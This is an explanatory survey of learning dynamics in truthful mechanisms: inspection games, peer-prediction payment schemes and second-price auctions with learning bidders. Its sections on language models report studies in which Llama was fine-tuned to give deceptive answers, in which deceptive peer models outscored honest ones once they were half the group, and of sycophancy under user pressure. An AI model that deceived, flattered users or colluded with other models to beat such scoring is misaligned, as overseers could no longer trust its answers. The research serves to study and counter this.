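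Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, show that attractors and sink equilibria don't match one to one in every game, although researchers had hoped they would. Each arrow represents a switch by one player, but learners can shift gradually at the same time and reach combinations that no arrow leads to. Biggar and Papadimitriou construct a two-player game in which two sink equilibria share one attractor. They also give a condition that guarantees a two-player game's sink equilibria define its attractors, and zero-sum games satisfy it.

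Checking a design for honesty one player at a time may miss this instability. Even if no arrow leads from a group of honest outcomes to a lie, players who learn simultaneously may still leave that group.

### When chance ends the cycle

Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated finite populations, in which citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group and never try anything new. Eventually, chance eliminates one strategy from each group, and the cycle stops.

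With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime nearly always died out if the penalty was either very high or barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between. Very high penalties work partly because the model divides every payoff difference by the largest one in the game, so a huge penalty makes inspectors slow to change their behaviour. Real inspectors might not slow down when penalties rise.

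When inspectors were very few, and so adapted much faster than citizens, the outcome instead depended on whether crime started above or below the equilibrium rate, which is 25% with the payoffs used above. If crime started below that rate, inspectors soon stopped checking and all citizens turned to crime. If it started above, all inspectors checked and crime disappeared.

That outcome depends on nobody exploring. If everyone lies and nobody checks, a single auditor who tried checking would earn 3 each time, and the other auditors would copy it. A little exploration would therefore restart the cycle, which is an improvement here.

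### How people play

*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) tested a game with the same structure in the laboratory. Employees chose whether to work or shirk, and employers chose whether to inspect. An employee caught shirking lost their wage. In the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. The participants played repeatedly. Employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time.

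At those rates, if the two sides chose independently, an employer earned about 21 points per round by inspecting and about 27 by not inspecting. Employers may have accepted this short-term loss to deter future shirking. Repeating the game also creates other equilibria, including some with much less shirking, so the result doesn't refute the theory.

Nosenzo and colleagues then let employers spend up to 5 points per round on punishing or rewarding employees, who lost or gained three times as much. A selfish employer would never do this in a single round, but shirking fell to 29% with either punishment or reward when employers had to inspect first. It fell to 15% when they could reward without inspecting. Punishment worked no better when employers could use it without inspecting.

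People may also respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009) state their explanation in the title of their study of laboratory inspection games, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. If inspectors don't fully anticipate how a harsher penalty will change behaviour, they don't cut inspections enough to cancel its effect.

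### Fixing the audit rate in advance

The cycle depends on the auditor's freedom to stop checking. Suppose instead that the auditor must check 30% of reports whatever happens. A lie then earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, compared with 0 for the truth. Honesty is strictly best, and the reporters' equation becomes

x' = −0.2x(1 − x).

Lying now declines from any starting point short of everybody lying. If reporters also switch at random, some lies remain, and how many depends on the audit rate:

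| Fixed audit rate | Average gain from a lie | Audit cost per report | Lies remaining at m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 26% | −0.04 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 30% | −0.20 | 0.30 | 4.8% |
| 40% | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.6% |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.0% |

Raising the audit rate modestly above 25% gives most of the benefit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces the idea of commitment to Michael Maschler's 1966 work. In theory, an inspector can commit to exactly the equilibrium rate, because an indifferent inspected party will choose to obey, and if they didn't, a tiny increase would make obeying the better choice. Learners need a larger increase. At exactly 25% they have no reason to prefer honesty, and random switching alone leads them to lie half of the time.

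Auditing 30% of reports costs 0.3 per report, and the auditor recovers almost none of it because there are few lies to catch. In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor recovers the full cost of audits on average. Committing to a fixed rate is therefore worthwhile only for someone harmed by lies. If each lie costs an organisation h, it loses 0.25h per report in the mixed equilibrium, so a fixed rate of 30% is better when h is above 1.2.

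An auditor rewarded only for catching lies would commit to an audit rate just below 25%, because everyone would then lie and the auditor would earn about 0.75 per report. Von Stengel's result excludes this case by requiring that the inspector prefer obedience to violation at the equilibrium audit rate.

Reporters must also be able to trust the auditor's commitment, because an auditor who sees only honest reports can save money by secretly skipping audits. Von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel" or other device that triggers inspections with a probability that the inspected party can verify.

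Honesty also requires that the audits not run out. Suppose the auditor can do only one audit for two reports, and the reporter can see whether the first report was audited. By von Stengel's formula, with the same penalty of 3, the auditor should check the first report with a probability of 20% and otherwise save the audit for the second. If the auditor commits to this, the first report is honest. But if the auditor checks the first report, the reporter knows that the second can't be checked and lies in it.

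A fixed rate also gives up flexibility. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider enforcement that can repair the harm from a violation as well as deter it. This gives the enforcer a reason to wait and respond to the violations that occur.

If the auditor starts adapting again, the cycle returns, and lying peaks higher if it had become rarer beforehand. Suppose a fixed audit rate of 30% has reduced lying to 1%, and the auditor then starts responding to payoffs. Audits rarely catch anything, so the audit rate soon falls below 25% and lying begins to spread. Under the replicator dynamics, lying peaks at 77%. If the fixed rate had first reduced lying to 0.1%, the peak would be 90%, because the audit rate would fall further before lies became common enough to make auditing worthwhile.

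## Peer prediction: paying for truthful reports that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for reports that can't be checked against a known correct answer. When two students grade the same essay, for example, there may be no correct grade on record, and a teacher who worked one out for every essay would no longer need the students. Peer prediction bases each person's pay on how well their report predicts someone else's report about the same thing. Graders who have read the same essay tend to form similar impressions, so an honest report should predict another grader's honest report better than a made-up one would.

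This argument assumes that the colleague reports honestly. If colleagues report in some other way, a different report best predicts theirs, so these schemes usually have dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one.

### Paying graders to agree

The simplest scheme pays a grader 1 for giving the same report as a colleague and 0 otherwise. Suppose each grader's impression of an essay is either High or Low. Both see High for 50% of essays and both see Low for 20%. For another 15%, the first grader sees High and the second sees Low, and for the remaining 15% it is the reverse.

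If everybody is truthful, a grader who sees High has a 77% chance of matching a colleague by saying so, and one who sees Low has a 57% chance. Saying the opposite is worse in both cases, so truth is a strict equilibrium, and it pays 0.7 on average. But graders who all say High for every essay always agree, and earn 1 without reading anything. Here is what a grader earns against each kind of colleague:

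| Grader's strategy | Truthful colleague | Colleague who always says High | Colleague who always says Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Always says High | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always says Low | 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose that a share x of graders are truthful and the rest always say High. A truthful grader earns 0.7x + 0.65(1 − x) and one who always says High earns 0.65x + (1 − x). The difference is 0.4x − 0.35, so truthful graders earn more only when they make up more than 87.5% of the total. (If the rest always say Low, the figure is 65%.) If graders also switch at random between the two strategies, the truthful state disappears at a switching rate of about 0.0017, roughly a seventh of the highest rate at which honesty survived in the first section's worked example.

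If one impression is rare, truthful reporting may not be an equilibrium. Suppose both graders see High for 75% of essays, both see Low for 7%, and they differ on 18%. A grader who sees Low still believes there is a 56% chance that the colleague saw High, and so does better by reporting High.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser solved this second problem in 2005, in the paper that gave peer prediction its name. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes their method, which converts each report into the prediction that an honest grader with that impression would make about a colleague, such as "56% likely to say High". It then pays for the prediction's accuracy, using a formula under which graders expect to earn most when the prediction matches their real belief. Truthful reporting is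 then a strict equilibrium even for graders with unusual impressions, provided that the designer knows how impressions are related.

The first problem remains. With the original 50–20–30 numbers and the Brier score, a standard formula, truthful reporting pays 0.60, always saying Low pays 0.63 and always saying High pays 0.89. Truthful reporting now beats always saying High once 70% of graders are truthful, down from 87.5%, but it beats always saying Low only once 78% are, up from 65%.

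Kong and colleagues show that, with two possible reports, choosing the formula carefully and changing the scheme slightly can make the truthful equilibrium pay more than any other. This should help people who can discuss which equilibrium to play, but learners may still not reach the truthful one if its basin of attraction is small.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Graders who always say High give matching reports on an essay they both grade, but their reports on two different essays would match just as often. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this fact in 2013 to design a scheme that researchers now usually call correlated agreement. A grader earns 1 for matching a colleague's report on the same essay, and loses 1 for matching the colleague's report on a different essay.

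Truthful graders match on the same essay 70% of the time. On different essays, they match with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, since each says High 65% of the time. They therefore earn 0.7 − 0.545 = 0.155 on average. Graders who always say High earn 1 − 1 = 0. A grader who always gives the same report earns 0 on average whatever the colleagues do, because a colleague is as likely to say High about one essay as about another.

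If x is the truthful share and the rest give constant reports, truth earns 0.155x, and the replicator equation becomes

x' = 0.155x²(1 − x).

The truthful share now grows from any starting point above zero. It grows slowly at first, because truthful graders gain only when they meet one another. It takes about 660 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, then only 36 more to reach 99%. Exploration helps because graders who occasionally try honesty give one another a reason to continue.

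The scheme can't remove one rival to truthful reporting, in which all graders swap the labels, saying High when they see Low and Low when they see High. Their reports are as closely related as before, so they still earn 0.155. With a share z of swappers, truth earns 0.155(x − z) and swapping earns the negative of that, so whichever is more common spreads. If the designer knows that High impressions are more common than Low ones, the designer can recognise the swap and reverse it.

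### Basin sizes in online courses

*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) compares payment schemes by the size of the basin of attraction for truthful reporting. It uses 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. For each of 104 assessment questions, it estimates how often graders gave each grade and how closely two graders' reports were related.

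They then tested each scheme on each question by starting 100 populations from random mixtures of strategies and running the replicator dynamics. Graders could tell the truth, give the same grade every time, shift every grade up or down by one, or merge neighbouring grades into one. The basin size was the percentage of populations that became entirely truthful.

Agreement pay and the 2005 method did poorly, as the example above suggests. The two most robust schemes were correlated agreement and the logarithmic peer truth serum, which compares how common a report is among people who did the same task with how common it is overall. The serum's good result assumed a very large number of graders per essay. With three graders, a realistic number for a course, it did worse, even though Shnayder and colleagues tested the three-grader version against fewer rival strategies.

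A simple extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme to more than two grades had basins of widely varying size because graders could merge grades, reporting two as one. In one of Shnayder and colleagues' invented examples, graders often confuse the lower two of three grades. The probabilities they give imply that graders earn 0.179 if all are truthful and 0.235 if all report the lowest grade for both. A grader who merges alone earns slightly less than truthful colleagues, so truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium, but it pays more than merging only when more than 95% of graders are truthful.

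The full version of correlated agreement also gives credit for pairs of different grades that occur together more often than by chance. In the same example, truthful reporting and merging then earn the same pay. Shnayder and colleagues broke such ties by adding a tiny cost to every dishonest strategy that requires reading the essay, reasoning that honesty is simpler. Without that cost, graders could drift from truth to merging without losing pay, and the teacher could no longer tell the two grades apart.

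As in the simulations of begging, basin sizes depend on which strategies and starting points the researchers include. Shnayder and colleagues also had to treat the students' actual reports as if they matched their impressions, because nobody can observe the impressions directly.

### People who were paid by their peers

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 online workers, who played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player in a group received a sweet from the same house, which was equally likely to be either of two types. One type gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave gummy bears otherwise. Players privately saw their own sweet and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown paid each player an amount that depended on what the others had said.

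Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Pay if all are truthful | Pay if all say the same | Games that ended truthful | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 5% | about 46% with all saying M&M's |
| Agreement, with equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 | under 4% | 36% with all saying gummy bears |
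| Saying the same is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | none | under 5% with a fixed three-to-one split |
| Saying the same pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | none | under 2% with all saying M&M's |

Basins of attraction can explain the first two results. Under the first rule, telling the truth pays more than always saying "M&M's" only if over 79% of the other players are truthful, and only about 16% of players began that way. Under the second, telling the truth pays more than always saying "gummy bears" only if over 85% of the others are truthful, and 32% began that way. In both cases, players who adjusted towards higher pay had reason to stop telling the truth.

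The results under the other two rules are harder to explain this way. Those rules stopped players from all saying the same thing, but honesty did not become the norm. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, possibly because the payments were too complicated to reason about. Weakening the dishonest equilibria is therefore not enough if players can't find the honest one.

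In a fifth treatment, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice until the payment rule gave people a reason to look for something better. That exploration led them away from honesty.

The experiment is a hard test for peer prediction. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, whereas a real grader on flat pay might be tempted not to read the essay. The same players also met in every round, which can create equilibria that a single round doesn't have. Kong and colleagues add that a real survey organiser would encourage people to be truthful, which nobody did in the experiment. Shnayder and colleagues mention a more promising experiment by Boi Faltings and others, in which workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative reports. Those workers had many possible reports to choose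 from, which may have made coordination harder.

### Which learners converge to truth

None of Gao and colleagues' rules used correlated agreement. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied that scheme mathematically in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. In their model, two learners repeatedly report one of two signals, each time about a new task.

Economists often assume only that learners have no regret, meaning that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more per round. Feng and colleagues' first result is that this assumption doesn't guarantee truthful reports under any scheme that bases each payment on a limited number of recent rounds. Two learners can follow a sequence of reports that doesn't depend on their signals and still have no regret.

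The positive result covers learners who keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned and choose among strategies according to those totals. The rule for choosing must treat all strategies alike, favour higher totals and approach certainty as one strategy pulls ahead. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size is an example. Under correlated agreement, two such learners are certain to end up both truthful or both swapping labels. The proof has four main steps:

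1. Always saying High earns 1 whenever the partner says High now and loses 1 whenever the partner said High in the previous round. These payments cancel over time, so the total for a constant report never leaves the range from −1 to 1.
2. The totals for truth and for swapping always add up to zero. Constant reports can therefore never pull far ahead of both, and each learner keeps trying at least one of the informative strategies.
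3. If one learner leans towards truth and the other towards swapping, both lose by it, so the mismatch cannot last.
4. If both lean the same way, each success raises the total for the strategy they share, which makes them use it more. With enough of a lead, they are unlikely ever to turn back.

In a later correction, Feng and colleagues added a condition that exploration must fade quickly enough as the leading strategy's advantage grows. Without this condition, the probability of using that strategy still approaches one, but learners might never completely stop using others. The theorem does not cover a Q-learner at a fixed temperature, because such a learner never stops exploring. It also assumes that learners can work out what every strategy would have earned, and it is limited to two signals. The paper's simulations add little support, since their signals did not satisfy the theorem's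 assumptions and their measure of convergence also counted learners who settled on uninformative reports.

### When an impression is finer than a grade

A real grader's impression of an essay can fall between High and Low. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) let impressions take any value on a scale, but graders can still report only High or Low. The teacher announces a dividing line, and an honest grader reports High for any impression above it.

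In their main example, an impression is the sum of the essay's quality and the grader's personal error, which both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and the same spread. Suppose the line is at 0.1 and a grader's impression is 0.11, so the honest report is High. But part of a good impression is usually luck, so the grader expects a colleague's impression to be closer to average and puts the chance that it exceeds 0.1 at only 48%. Low is therefore the better report under agreement pay.

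Once graders just above 0.1 say Low, the line has moved up, perhaps to 0.13. Graders just above the new line now have the same reason to say Low, and the line keeps rising until everybody says Low about everything. A line that starts below 0 falls until everybody says High. The only informative equilibrium is a line at exactly 0, and it is unstable because any error in placing the line grows. This instability would not appear in a model with only two impressions. With the line at 0.1, a typical grader above it expects a colleague to agree 64% of the time and a typical grader below it 69%, so truthful reporting looks like a strict equilibrium.

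Correlated agreement reverses the movement, so the line returns to 0 from any finite starting point, and 0 is now stable. Reports remain informative, but the teacher can no longer decide what they mean, because graders will end up reporting High for half of the essays whatever line the teacher announced. If the graders in the earlier example had impressions of this kind, their 65% share of High reports would drift to 100% under agreement pay and to 50% under correlated agreement.

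If essays fall into two clearly separate groups, few impressions lie near the line between them, and that line can be stable even under agreement pay.

Frongillo and colleagues also propose remedying this by asking graders for more detail than the teacher needs. In the bell-curve example, if graders choose among four grades and the scheme treats neighbouring grades as agreeing, the dividing lines settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can then convert the four grades into High and Low at whichever line is closest to the intended standard.

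This doesn't help if graders can base their reports on something irrelevant that they all see, such as the essay's length. Suppose half of the essays are long, and length is unrelated to the graders' impressions. Graders who say High for every long essay and Low for every short one always agree about the same essay, and agree about different essays half of the time. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under correlated agreement, more than three times what truthful reporting earns. Truthful reporting earns more only if over 76% of graders are truthful. Its basin against a shared cue is therefore much smaller than its very large basin against constant reports.

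### Language models as peers

Developers face the same problem as the teacher when they train a language model on questions whose answers they can't check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction both to evaluate models and to train them. Several models answer the same question, and they take turns as source and target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

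log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

In one example, a wrong answer to a legal question lowered the expert's log-probability for another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, giving the wrong answer a score of −16.4. The expert does not need to be given correct answers and may be much weaker than the models it scores. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict both correct answers and likely mistakes.

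Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if all the models share the same background beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many models and experts whose beliefs come from the same distribution. But the proof doesn't rule out that a model could deviate and get the same reward, so it doesn't show that the honest equilibrium is strict. Such ties do occur in a related scheme from *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), where a model's reward doesn't change if it consistently swaps its answers, even when all the others are honest.

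For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Without any training, the model answered 50.8% of questions correctly.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of truthful training | Share of the loss regained |
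|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Peer prediction restored more accuracy than training on direct ratings from a judge model, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the score favours true answers. The experiment doesn't test whether honesty is an attractor, because Qiu and colleagues scored the answers in advance. The answers came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive. The other copies did not change their behaviour as the trained model improved, as they would if all the models were learning together.

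Model size had an unexpected effect. Direct judging improves with larger judges, but peer prediction worked best with small experts. In a test on models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely each kind of score tracked whether answers were correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for direct judging |
|---|---|---|
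| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. Witnesses make little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but an honest witness greatly helps a weak juror and a dishonest one greatly harms them. This could explain why the advantage shrinks with larger experts, but not why scores from the largest expert were higher for wrong answers. The method's success also varied by subject. Across mathematical topics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

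### One model as its own peers

The peers can also be several answers from the same model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled a group of answers to each true-or-false question while a simulated user pressed for one side. With each answer, the model also predicted how the group's answers would be split. They trained the model with Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), which rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. After training, the model gave way to pressure on 4% of questions instead of 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

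Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four schemes that all have a truthful equilibrium. Only two of them reduced the model's tendency to give way. In one of the schemes that failed, no equilibrium is rewarded more than truth, whereas one of the successful schemes does have such an equilibrium. Having a truthful equilibrium, even a well-rewarded one, therefore did not predict the effect of training. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the successful schemes worked because they give larger rewards for rarer answers, but they call this a conjecture because they tested only four schemes on one dataset.

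### Peers that collude or share errors

Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four copies of Llama in which one, two or three had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but deceivers scored better once they made up half the group. The models did not have to communicate or plan for this to happen. Training would reward deception in the latter case, so the outcome would depend on whether honest models started in the majority.

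A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, was harder to mislead. On average, a model that switched to deception on its own lowered its score whatever the others did. But when three of the four models were deceptive, the honest one no longer consistently outscored them. Qiu and colleagues describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

Honest models can cause similar trouble if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three models have learned the same wrong date for a battle. An answer with that date helps the expert predict the other two answers, while the correct date may not, so the shared error can earn the higher score, as essay length can in the grading example. Mytsyk and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

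Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to do so if they are both accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Peer prediction may therefore be less reliable for the strongest models, which people find hardest to check.

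Using different kinds of models as peers helps somewhat. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had small models from three developers answer mathematics problems in turn, and used the last answer as a reference for training the others. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, although the models had no correct answers to learn from. Qiu and colleagues' results by subject suggest, however, that mathematics is a favourable case.

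*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how much variety reduces shared errors, using 15 models from five families. When researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. A designer who mixes families should still expect the peers to share some mistakes.

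## Truthful bidding in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to them, whatever anyone else bids. In peer prediction, by contrast, truthful reporting is the best choice only if enough other people are truthful.

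To see why no bid does better than the truthful one, suppose the item is worth v to a bidder and the highest rival bid is p. If p is below v, a bid of v wins and earns v − p. Any other bid above p earns the same, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, and any bid below p earns nothing. If p is above v, a bid of v earns nothing, and a bid high enough to win would cost more than the item is worth. If p equals v, every bid earns nothing.

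Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other bid and sometimes better. A strictly dominant strategy is always better than the alternatives. Learners respond to differences in payoff, so they may have no reason to bid truthfully when another bid does equally well.

### Never worse, but often no better

Suppose two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, and neither ever bids more than its value. If both are truthful, the high bidder wins and pays 0.5. It would earn the same by bidding 0.6 or 0.9, so it has no incentive to bid exactly 1. This indifference is harmless because the high bidder's bid doesn't set the price.

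The low bidder's bid sets the price. But as long as the high bidder bids above 0.5, the low bidder loses with any bid up to 0.5, so bidding 0.5 earns it no more than bidding 0.1. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the high bidder to bid 1 and the low bidder to bid 0, and the auctioneer then gets nothing.

A reduced version of the auction shows how far learning gets. Let the high bidder choose between 1 and 0.25, and the low bidder between 0.5 and 0. Write x and y for their probabilities of bidding truthfully. Truth gains the high bidder 0.5 whenever the low bidder is truthful, and it gains the low bidder 0.25 whenever the high bidder underbids. The replicator dynamics are

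x' = 0.5x(1 − x)y,

y' = 0.25y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Both bidders become more truthful over time, but the low bidder learns only when the high bidder underbids, which happens less often as the high bidder learns. If x and y are the rates at which the high and low bidders bid truthfully, (1 − y)√x stays constant as they learn. If both start at 50%, the high bidder becomes fully truthful while the low bidder stops at 65%. The average price is then 0.32, compared with 0.5 if both were fully truthful.

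Random switching can make this worse. If both bidders switch at the same low rate, the low bidder ends up truthful about 60% of the time, even if it started at 100%. Its own switching moves it away from truthful bidding, and it gains from returning only when the high bidder occasionally bids low. If the high bidder switches ten times as often as the low bidder, the figure rises to 86%. As in the Lewis game, the ratio of the two rates matters more than their level.

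### Where bidding algorithms settle

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, proved that multiplicative-weights learners with a full range of bids also fail to converge to truthful bidding. The high bidder ends up choosing at random among bids between the low bidder's value and its own. The low bidder keeps a positive probability on every bid from zero up to its value. In simulations with values of 1 and 0.5, the high bidder almost always won and paid about 0.27 on average. The average price was 0.26 with "follow the perturbed leader", another standard algorithm, which adds random noise to each bid's past record and picks the best.

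The proof works by counting the auctions from which the low bidder can learn. The low bidder's weights change only when the high bidder bids low enough to be beaten. The high bidder gives up such bids so quickly that their expected number stays bounded however long the auctions continue, so the low bidder eventually stops learning.

In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) extended this result to all deterministic truthful auctions, provided the winner makes a profit. They also found that relative learning speed matters. In the reduced auction, a low bidder that learns four times as fast as its rival ends up truthful 88% of the time, and one that learns ten times as fast does so 98% of the time. Full truthfulness requires the ratio of learning rates to grow without limit as the number of auctions grows. A designer can't rely on the low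 bidder learning faster, since whoever sets an algorithm's learning rate may not know whether the algorithm will be the low bidder.

A better learning algorithm wouldn't necessarily help either. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of learners, including multiplicative weights, almost entirely stops using strictly dominated strategies. The result requires only that learners abandon any action that has done worse than some alternative in nearly every round so far. A low bidder's bid of 0.1 has tied with 0.5 in nearly every round, so these learners need not abandon it.

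First-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, have no truthful equilibrium, since a truthful winner earns nothing. Yet the results of Kolumbus and Nisan's learners were better for the auctioneer in these auctions, with the price settling near 0.5 for the same values. The high bidder saves money by lowering its bid, so its bid keeps returning to a level the low bidder can beat, and the low bidder's choices continue to matter. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for learners that rarely use bids with poor average records, provided that play converges.

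*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) gives a similar guarantee without that condition. It covers learners who, in the long run, couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one bid with another. The same property guarantees little in a second-price auction, because a low bidder that always loses couldn't have gained by bidding differently.

### Lying to one's own bidding agent

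Advertisers often tell software what a click is worth to them and let it bid. Suppose a click is worth 0.4 to one advertiser and 0.5 to another, and both use multiplicative-weights agents. If both report their true values, the first always loses. If the first instead reports a value of 1, its agent almost always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction. So although truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the auction itself, the first advertiser has a reason to misreport its value to its own agent.

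The lie works because it puts the rival's agent in the losing position, where it stops learning. The lie also gives the item to the user who values it less. Kolumbus and Nisan found many equilibria between users who choose their reports strategically. In each, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports anything below a limit slightly under twice the exaggerator's true value. Prices vary so widely across these equilibria that Kolumbus and Nisan could not predict the auctioneer's revenue.

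In a first-price auction for one item, by contrast, users have no lasting reason to lie to their agents. The agents' bidding leads to the same outcome as a truthful second-price auction, where exaggerating a value only risks paying too much. But this doesn't hold for every first-price format. When two users with equal values competed for two advertising slots, one did best by reporting the highest value allowed and the other by reporting about 54% of their true value. That left the auctioneer with 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both reported honestly.

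### Why Q-learners gave the opposite result

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that second-price auctions did very well and first-price auctions did badly. For each format, they ran 1,000 simulations in which a pair of Q-learners played a million auctions.

| | Kolumbus and Nisan | Banchio and Skrzypacz |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Multiplicative weights | Q-learning |
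| Bidders' values | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Highest bid allowed | The bidder's value | 0.95 |
| What a bidder learns from | The payoff of every possible bid | The payoff of the bid it made |
| Average price, second-price auction | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Average price, first-price auction | About 0.5 | 0.24 |

The bidders' values and the cap on bids probably explain most of the difference in second-price auctions. When both values are 1, neither bidder always loses. If both bid 0.95, each wins half of the time and earns 0.025 on average, while a bidder who drops to 0.90 earns nothing. This makes the equilibrium strict, which is why Banchio and Skrzypacz capped bids below the true value. If they had allowed bids of 1, a bidder facing a truthful opponent would have earned nothing whether it bid 1 or less.

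Another of their experiments suggests that dominance had little to do with the result. They tried auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, so no strategy is dominant. The learners still always reached 0.95 when most of the weight was on the losing bid.

In first-price auctions, how high Q-learners bid depended on the feedback they received. Suppose both bid 0.30 until one discovers that 0.35 wins more often. The other starts losing, experiments, and eventually bids 0.35 too. Each again wins half of the auctions but pays more. Their estimates for 0.30 still date from when both bid 0.30, so that bid looks more profitable and they tend to return to it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the learners update their estimates for every bid after each auction, the estimate for 0.30 fell as soon as the rival bid 0.35, and bids rose to about 0.90. Google began telling bidders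 the lowest bid that would have won when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019.

Exploration mattered less than these differences, though its direction was important. Keeping a small, constant rate of random bids didn't change the pattern in either format. Learners that started a second-price auction with low bids rose to 0.95 if they explored enough and otherwise stayed low. But when exploration favoured low bids, prices fell below 0.95 even in second-price auctions.

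Later simulations show that these results don't hold for every learner. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low first-price bids depend on the Q-learners' starting estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many settings at once and found almost no difference in revenue between the two formats for Q-learners with constant values. Second-price auctions raised more revenue with learners that also used other information about each auction, and first-price auctions raised more with algorithms that spread a limited budget over many auctions.

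### The same weakness in other mechanisms

Economists have designed many systems that rely on people to avoid weakly dominated strategies. In 1994, Tomas Sjöström proposed one that could, in theory, implement almost any rule for turning people's preferences into an economic outcome. Players who discard their weakly dominated strategies, and then any that have become strictly dominated, reach the outcome the planner wants.

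Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, asked whether learners would reach the honest equilibrium. The mechanism they studied has other sets of Nash equilibria, often with very different payoffs. When better strategies grow faster, as in the replicator dynamics, play can end in any of these sets. This can happen even if every strategy is in use at the start and play does not begin very close to where it ends.

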